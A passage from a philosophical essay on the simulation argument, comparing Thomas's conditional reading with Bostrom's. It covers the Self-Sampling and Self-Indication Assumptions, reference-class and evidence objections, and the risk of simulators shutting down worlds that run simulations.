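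If the 10 percent is her probability of B conditional on her being non-simulant, then, as in Thomas's example, the odds are 10 to 1 that she is a simulant. If it is her overall probability of B, Calibration divides it into a probability of 0.1 × 100/101, or about 9.9 percent, that she is a simulant in B and about 0.1 percent that she is non-simulant in B. The remaining 90 percent is her probability of being non-simulant in A.

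| | 10 percent is conditional on being non-simulant | 10 percent is the overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| Overall probability of B | 92 percent | 10 percent |
| Probability of B if she is non-simulant | 10 percent | 0.11 percent |
| Expected ratio if she is non-simulant | 10 | 0.11 |
| Probability that she is a simulant | 91 percent | 9.9 percent |

The gap between the two readings widens as the number of simulants grows. If B has a million simulants per non-simulant person, the conditional reading gives odds of 100,000 to 1. On the overall reading, the probability of being a simulant stays just under 10 percent, and the expected ratio can never exceed 1/9. Bostrom's estimate of computing power is therefore crucial only on the conditional reading, since once the number of simulants is large, increasing it further makes almost no difference on the overall reading.

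Bostrom reasons in the second way, and in his FAQ he now calls his credence in being a simulant only a "substantial probability". Thomas reasons in the first way to avoid Birch's objection. Avoiding it is a good reason to state the estimate conditionally, but it does not show that a forecaster who accepts Calibration should still arrive at 10 percent.

### Which reading is right?

Two rival principles about self-location lead to different answers. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, I should reason as if I were a random sample from all the observers in my reference class. (In its strong form, the sample is from all the moments of those observers' lives.) Under the Self-Indication Assumption, given that I exist, I should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal.

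Suppose that, before I take account of my own existence, A has a probability of 90 percent and B 10 percent, and that both contain the same number of non-simulant people. As philosophers usually apply the Self-Sampling Assumption, learning that I am in the class doesn't change these probabilities, because the class has members either way. So 10 percent is B's overall probability. If I then learn that I am non-simulant, B's probability drops to 0.11 percent, because everyone in A is non-simulant, but only one person in 101 in B is.

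Under the Self-Indication Assumption, I give B 101 times as much weight when I learn that I am in the class, because B has 101 times as many people. That raises its probability to 92 percent. Learning that I am non-simulant then brings it back to exactly 10 percent, its value on the conditional reading.

This is awkward for Carlsmith, because the first chapter of his thesis defends the Self-Indication Assumption as the better of the two. But he is wary of applying it, partly because it seems to make him certain that the universe is infinite, and he does not know how to count observers in an infinite universe. He leaves open what it implies for simulation arguments.

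Thomas's rule that credences should match known chances offers a way to argue for the conditional reading without starting from either assumption. He also uses the rule to defend indifference. In *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, he applies it to a case in which humanity has a 1/2 chance of dying out after 100 billion people have lived and a 1/2 chance of lasting until 100 quadrillion have lived. I then learn that I am the 70 billionth person.

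According to the Doomsday Argument, I should now be almost certain that humanity will die out early, because a random person is a million times more likely to have my exact birth rank if humanity dies out early than if it lasts. Thomas replies that I should have a credence of 1/2 in early extinction after I learn my birth rank, because I only know my place in history at that point. Before that, I should have been extremely confident that humanity would last. He grants that this is surprising, but before I learn my birth rank I know almost nothing about who or when I am, and we have few firm intuitions about what to believe in that state.

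From the link between credence and chance, Thomas derives a more general principle, which he calls Proportionality. Let N be an expected number of people, calculated from the known chances. For any properties X and Y, my credence that I have X, given that I have Y, should be:

N(people with both X and Y) / N(people with Y)

In the Doomsday case, the expected number of people who live in a long-lasting humanity is half of 100 quadrillion, and the expected number who live in a short-lived one is half of 100 billion. Someone who knows only that she is a person should therefore think the long future is a million times as likely as the short one.

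Proportionality implies that the odds that I am a simulant equal the ratio of the expected number of simulants to the expected number of non-simulant people. If there is a 10 percent chance of 100 simulants for each non-simulant, and a 90 percent chance of none, the expected ratio is 10 simulants to each non-simulant, so the odds that I am a simulant are 10 to 1.

An expected ratio and a ratio of expected numbers can come apart, as the earlier coin example showed, but under Proportionality they agree whenever every possible world has some non-simulant people in the class. Suppose a world has chance c and contains s simulants and n non-simulants. If I am non-simulant, my credence in that world should be proportional to c × n. To find the expected ratio, I multiply that credence by s/n and add up the results for all the worlds. The n cancels, which leaves:

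Exp(Rat | R & G) = (sum of c × s) / (sum of c × n)

The numerator is the expected number of simulants, and the denominator is the expected number of non-simulants. So when the chances are known, High Expectation means that the expected number of simulants is much larger than the expected number of non-simulants.

This defence of High Expectation is an inference from the two papers. In "Simulation Expectation", Thomas cites the Doomsday paper only in connection with Calibration, but the inference is a natural one. Suppose a random device has a 10 percent chance of going off tomorrow, and our descendants will create 100 simulants per person if and only if it does. If I learn that I am a particular person at the ground level, it seems that I should give the device a 10 percent probability of going off, as I would any other device with that chance. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, I should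 give it 0.11 percent. Anyone who follows Carlsmith in cutting Creators has to accept some result of this kind.

Thomas's approach also has strange results. If a longer future would contain a million distant groups of exact duplicates of everyone alive in the shorter one, I could never learn which group I was in. Proportionality therefore implies that I should be extremely confident in the longer future, even though its chance is only 1/2. Thomas accepts this. He is more critical of the Self-Indication Assumption, at least as a claim about evidence, because it may be certain for me from the outset that I exist. But where the chances are known, his own principle favours large populations in much the same way.

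The defence is also incomplete, because much of our uncertainty about simulations is not about chance. An asteroid strike may be a matter of chance, but it is not a matter of chance whether a computer can be conscious, or whether it is physically possible to simulate experience using few resources. Carlsmith finds it particularly odd to dismiss the view that simulants can't be conscious merely because there would be more people like us if they could.

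For such cases, Thomas suggests that our judgements of plausibility may already be conditional on our place in the world, because when we call two theories equally plausible, we normally take for granted that we know who and where we are. For example, if we ask which theory an angel in heaven would find more plausible before looking to see how the universe was going, we are imagining someone who already knows where he is. Thomas does not claim to have shown that our judgements about consciousness and computing are of this kind, but if they are, a 10 percent estimate about these matters should also be given the conditional reading.

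## What our evidence shows and what we should predict

A high expected ratio supports Sim only if Admissibility also holds, meaning that the rest of my evidence changes neither the odds nor the expected ratio. Thomas points out that it is hard to find a reference class for which both premises are plausible, and that the classic argument has much the same difficulty.

If we define the class by everything I know about myself, admissibility is trivially true, because I have no further evidence. But if I am non-simulant, our descendants are unlikely to simulate anyone who fits such a detailed description, so the expected ratio is low. If the class instead includes most people who have ever lived, the expected ratio may well be high, but it is hard to tell whether the rest of my evidence is irrelevant.

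The result can be the same whether we include a fact in the definition or treat it as further evidence. Suppose the expected ratio in some class is 3,600, and a fact is true of every non-simulant member but only one simulant member in 100. If we leave the fact out of the definition, it is further evidence with a Bayes factor of 1/100, so the odds that I am a simulant are at least 36 to 1. If we include it, the definition excludes 99 of every 100 simulants, and the expected ratio drops to 36. Either way, we have to judge how common the fact is among simulants and non-simulants.

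### Bookshelves and squid

Carlsmith gives an example in which the class is defined too narrowly. Our descendants simulate the 21st century as accurately as they can, but no record survives of the books on his shelves, so none of their simulants owns exactly those books. If the class contains only people with his books, the expected ratio is about zero. That does not show that he is non-simulant, because Thomas's inequality only sets a minimum for the odds. He could be a simulant whose bookshelf matches none at the ground level. It makes more sense to leave the books out of the definition and ask whether a simulant is less likely to own them than a non-simulant. There is no obvious reason to think so.

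Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, objects that lacking a reason to think evidence favours one side is different from having a reason to think it is neutral. He imagines a woman who has had an unusual evening of baseball, vodka, bootleg recordings and a stubbed toe. He defines a "suman" as a human who has had such an evening or a simulant who has not. Such evenings are rare, so if 90 percent of people are simulants, about 90 percent are sumans. But she has had one, so she is a suman only if she is human. If she treats the evening as irrelevant to whether she is a simulant, her credence that she is a suman must drop from 90 percent to 10 percent. Weatherson asks why she should not instead treat it as irrelevant to whether she is a suman, and conclude that she is probably human.

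One answer is that the evening, with its vodka and stubbed toe, would have to be 81 times as likely for a human as for a simulant, which is a lot to assume. Carlsmith's approach offers a more positive reason, based on what we should have thought before we observed anything. If a world contains one original 21st century and nine simulated ones of the same size, his bookshelf is no more likely to turn up in the original than in any particular simulation, so the probability that it is in a simulation is 90 percent.

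The same approach has a stranger result in Carlsmith's squid case. Suppose humanity is alone in a finite universe and will soon run vast numbers of simulations, but a strictly enforced law allows them to contain only squid-people who live early in the history of their own civilization. If we count only people on variants of 21st-century Earth, our descendants create no simulants in the class, and Thomas's argument gives us no reason to think we are simulants. Carlsmith suggests that we should still worry. Before observing anything, we might have thought it equally likely that humans would simulate squid and that some other animal would simulate humans who wrongly expect to simulate squid. If the class is broad enough to cover both, being human is not evidence about whether we are simulated.

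That judgement is much shakier than the one about books. A large number of simulations can make up for some error in it. If the first kind of world is ten times as likely as the second, but each simulating planet runs 1,000 simulated planets, the odds are still about 100 to 1 that we are simulants. Carlsmith is wary of this reasoning, which is close to the epistemic version of Pascal's mugging.

Ordinary facts about a person's life might also matter. If simulators prefer interesting lives, a dull life is some evidence of being non-simulant. Thomas follows Bostrom in treating such considerations as weak and speculative, and notes that dull people might well appear in a whole-world simulation run for the sake of someone more interesting.

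### A vast, mostly lifeless universe

A more serious difficulty is Weatherson's argument that a person who sees a dagger and a simulant who seems to see one might have different evidence, even if their experiences are the same. If so, an unsimulated person might have evidence that no simulant could share. She might have this evidence without being able to tell, since people do not always know exactly what their evidence is.

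Thomas draws on a partial answer from the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues that most everyday beliefs are true in a sufficiently rich simulation. If I am a simulant, my word "eyeballs" refers to whatever people in my world see with, so I do have eyeballs, and knowing this is no evidence about whether I am a simulant. But this answer works less well for beliefs about distant places and times, where simulators could more easily deceive us.

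Thomas therefore restates the objection with a different fact. The universe is more than ten billion years old, and for much of that time vast expanses of it contained no life. Simulators could save effort by creating a small inhabited region and making the rest only appear to exist. Suppose I am non-simulant and, as the philosopher Timothy Williamson holds, my evidence is what I know. Then my evidence seems to include the fact that my world really is vast and mostly lifeless.

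This leads to a dilemma about how to define the reference class. If the definition requires a world that really is vast and mostly lifeless, it excludes most simulants, and the expected ratio is low. If the definition leaves this out, Admissibility fails, because I have further evidence that I am non-simulant. A very high expected ratio can still support Sim if a few simulated worlds meet the description, as in the example where a fact is true of one simulant in 100, but a higher ratio doesn't help if none do.

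Thomas considers this the most interesting philosophical objection to his argument. Someone could give the empirical reply that our descendants would simulate enough vast, lifeless worlds, but Thomas concentrates on three other replies.

If evidence is only a matter of how things appear, then my evidence is that my world appears vast and mostly lifeless, and the same is true for simulants in worlds made to look that way. The definition can therefore include this appearance without greatly reducing the expected ratio. But Weatherson argues that the objection returns if evidence consists of the stimulation of our sense organs, because a simulant does not have real eyes to stimulate. Thomas also notes that his probability calculations require evidence to be a proposition, and it is not always clear which proposition a defender of appearances has in mind.

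Thomas prefers to count facts about the world as evidence, so he also asks whether I know that my world is vast and mostly lifeless. Bostrom, replying to Weatherson in 2005, argued that in a world where simulants are the great majority, "illusions are ubiquitous", and someone who knows this cannot just assume that things are as they appear. Thomas cannot use this reply as it stands, because his argument doesn't assume that simulants are the majority.

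Thomas's version starts with a class defined only by appearances. If I am non-simulant, appearances are generally accurate, so learning that the world is as it appears hardly changes the expected ratio. By Calibration*, the odds that I am a simulant, given only those appearances, are at least that ratio. Suppose the ratio is 10 and no simulated world is really vast and mostly lifeless. Then the probability, given only appearances, that my world is vast and mostly lifeless is at most 1/11, or about 9 percent. Thomas thinks this could prevent me from knowing that my world is like this, even if it is.

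A comparison makes this plausible. Suppose a museum visitor can't tell copies from originals and has good reason to think the odds are 10 to 1 that the painting in front of her is a copy. Even if it is the original, she doesn't seem to know that it is. But someone who thinks perception gives us direct knowledge of the world may reject the comparison, because he would not start from appearances alone. Thomas says he has no compelling argument for this reply but finds it defensible.

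Thomas also considers conceding that a non-simulant person knows her world is vast and mostly lifeless, and that her evidence therefore strongly supports her being non-simulant. Even so, she is badly placed to judge whether she has this evidence, since general appearances suggest that she does not. It might then be reasonable for her to have a high credence that she is a simulant, or to stop believing that the world is exactly as it seems. This reply would keep much of the argument's practical force but give up Sim as he defines it, because Sim is a claim about what the evidence supports. In the 2021 version, Thomas admitted that the available replies were not as strong as he might wish.

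### Finding or running simulations

Bostrom argued in New Scientist (2006) that if we were ever about to switch on our own ancestor simulations, this would be strong evidence against the first two propositions of his trilemma. Only the third would remain, so we could be highly confident that we live in an ancestor simulation ourselves. Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, agrees that people who create ancestor simulations should conclude that they are already in one.

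Thomas denies that this follows. Suppose I find a secret laboratory that is running quadrillions of whole-world simulations. By the rule for Bayes factors, this discovery raises the odds that I am a simulant only if simulants are more likely than non-simulants to make it. Thomas follows the philosopher Peter Lewis in saying that simulants may well be less likely to make it, because most simulated worlds probably contain few simulations of their own.

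For example, suppose people at the ground level create 100 simulated worlds, the people in each of those create 100 more, and the process stops there. About 99 percent of all the worlds then run no simulations. If every world has the same population, someone who knows only this should give odds of 10,100 to 1 that she is a simulant. If she then learns that her world runs simulations, she must be either at the ground level or in one of the 100 worlds directly below it. The odds drop to 100 to 1, so she is still almost certainly a simulant.

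The drop can matter more when the initial odds are lower. Suppose the odds that I am a simulant are 10 to 1, and that 10 percent of ground-level worlds run simulations but only 1 percent of simulated worlds do.

| My world | Initial weight | Chance that it runs simulations | Weight if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 10 | 1 percent | 0.1 |
| Ground level | 1 | 10 percent | 0.1 |

If I were certain that I was not a simulant, I would give a 10 percent probability to our world running simulations. Since I am probably a simulant, my forecast should be only 0.2/11, or about 1.8 percent. If I then learn that our world does run simulations, the odds that I am a simulant fall from 10:1 to 1:1.

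The discovery lowers the odds that I am a simulant even though it raises the expected ratio. Suppose the initial odds come from Thomas's example, which has a 10 percent chance of 100 simulants for every non-simulant person. If I am a non-simulant, the discovery rules out the case with no simulants, so it raises the expected ratio from 10 to 100. But it is also evidence against my being a simulant, so Admissibility no longer holds for the old class. We could narrow the class to people whose world runs simulations. Only about one in 100 simulants belongs to this class, so its ratio is 1, which matches the new odds.

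These figures are only illustrative. If simulated worlds were as likely as ground-level worlds to run simulations, the discovery would leave the odds at 10 to 1. If simulated worlds were more likely to run them, the odds would rise.

The effect also depends on what I learn. I can't see inside the laboratory's computers, so perhaps I learn only that my world appears to run simulations. Simulators could create that appearance without running any further simulations, which makes it weaker evidence that I am non-simulant. But the appearance would be strong evidence that I am a simulant only if it were much more common among simulants than among non-simulants, and Thomas sees no reason to expect this.

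Exact duplicates are a clearer exception. In Elga's paper, Dr Evil is safe in a base on the Moon when he learns that someone has made a duplicate of him on Earth, with experiences just like his. Elga argues that Dr Evil should take very seriously the possibility that he is the duplicate. If I found simulations that contain exact duplicates of me, I might be in a similar position.

Carlsmith describes a scientist in a white room who plans to press a button. If she is non-simulant, pressing it will create nine simulants whose experiences exactly match hers, including the room and the plan. If she is a simulant, the button will do nothing. One non-simulant person and nine simulants share her experiences, so while she plans to press the button, the odds are 9 to 1 that she is a simulant. But if she presses it and confirms that it worked, she can be certain that she is non-simulant. In this case,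 being about to run simulations is evidence that she is a simulant, as Bostrom claims, but actually running them is evidence that she is not.

### The risk of termination

That difference matters if simulators might shut down worlds that try to run simulations. Thomas quotes Peter Jenkins to show why Sim could have practical importance. Jenkins argued in 2006 that we very probably live in a historical simulation. He expects its creators to end it when the technology to run such simulations first becomes widely available inside it, to avoid simulations within simulations. He put that date at about 2050 and concluded that planning beyond it would be futile.

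Even if we grant the shutdown, that conclusion requires very high odds that we are simulants. At 10 to 1, there is still a one in 11 chance that we are not, and plans for the distant future would keep about one eleventh of their expected value. At thousands to one, they would keep almost none. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, draws the milder conclusion that the risk of shutdown weakens the case for efforts to improve the far future, whether or not we can reduce the risk. In his New Scientist article, Bostrom advises people who think they are in a simulation to keep using past trends, science and common sense to make predictions. This is sensible for most purposes, but we could learn little from past trends about a shutdown that our own technology sets off.

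Greene explains why simulators might respond this way. The ground-level computer does all the computing for the simulations below it, so simulations within simulations could quickly exhaust it. Programmers today usually terminate a program that uses up a computer's resources. Simulators could instead change the simulated world, for example by making its inhabitants lose interest in simulations, but the changed world could then be useless for research into how history might have gone.

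He illustrates the decision with Margaret, a computer scientist who can run millions of simulations of her own past. Her program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret chooses to run simulations. Greene sets the value of running the program at 1 if she is at the ground level and −1 if she is in a simulation, and the value of not running it at 0.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what we should expect if we learn that someone has chosen it. If Margaret chooses to run the program, the ground-level Margaret probably did so too, so she herself is probably in a simulation, and running the program has a negative expected value. Causal decision theory considers only what the act would bring about, which may leave her without a stable choice. Running the program seems more dangerous as she becomes more confident that she will do it, and safer as her confidence falls.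 If she decides against it for reasons that would equally persuade the ground-level Margaret, she can infer that nobody ran the simulations and that she is at the ground level. Greene tentatively concludes that we, too, should believe that we live at the ground level and should not run ancestor simulations.

Thomas disputes the inference that anyone who creates simulations must already be in one, but the case for caution doesn't depend on it. Suppose that 10 percent of simulated worlds and 10 percent of ground-level worlds try to switch on simulations, and that simulators shut down nine in ten of the simulated worlds that try. Only 1 percent of simulated worlds then succeed, as in the table. If the initial odds of being simulated are 10 to 1, reaching the switch leaves them unchanged, and pressing it has about an 82 percent chance of ending the world. The odds fall to 1 to 1 only for those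 who press it and survive.

Caution also doesn't require belief in Sim. Greene relies on the principle that it is irrational to run an experiment unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. He suggests that if physicists had found even a 0.001 percent chance that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a catastrophic implosion, only extreme benefits could have justified using it. Someone who sees just a 1 percent chance that they are a simulant, and makes the same assumption about shutdowns, faces a 0.9 percent risk. But Greene's case depends much more on what simulators would do than on the exact odds that we are simulants, and he has little evidence about that.

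Our survival so far is not very reassuring. Saad notes that we have seen no sign of other advanced civilizations, which suggests that few have ever been able to trigger a shutdown of our universe. So we have no long record of others running simulations safely.

If people at the ground level followed Greene's advice, there would be fewer simulants, and High Expectation would be harder to defend. But they would have to follow it very reliably, because even a tiny chance that they run simulations can keep the expected ratio high.
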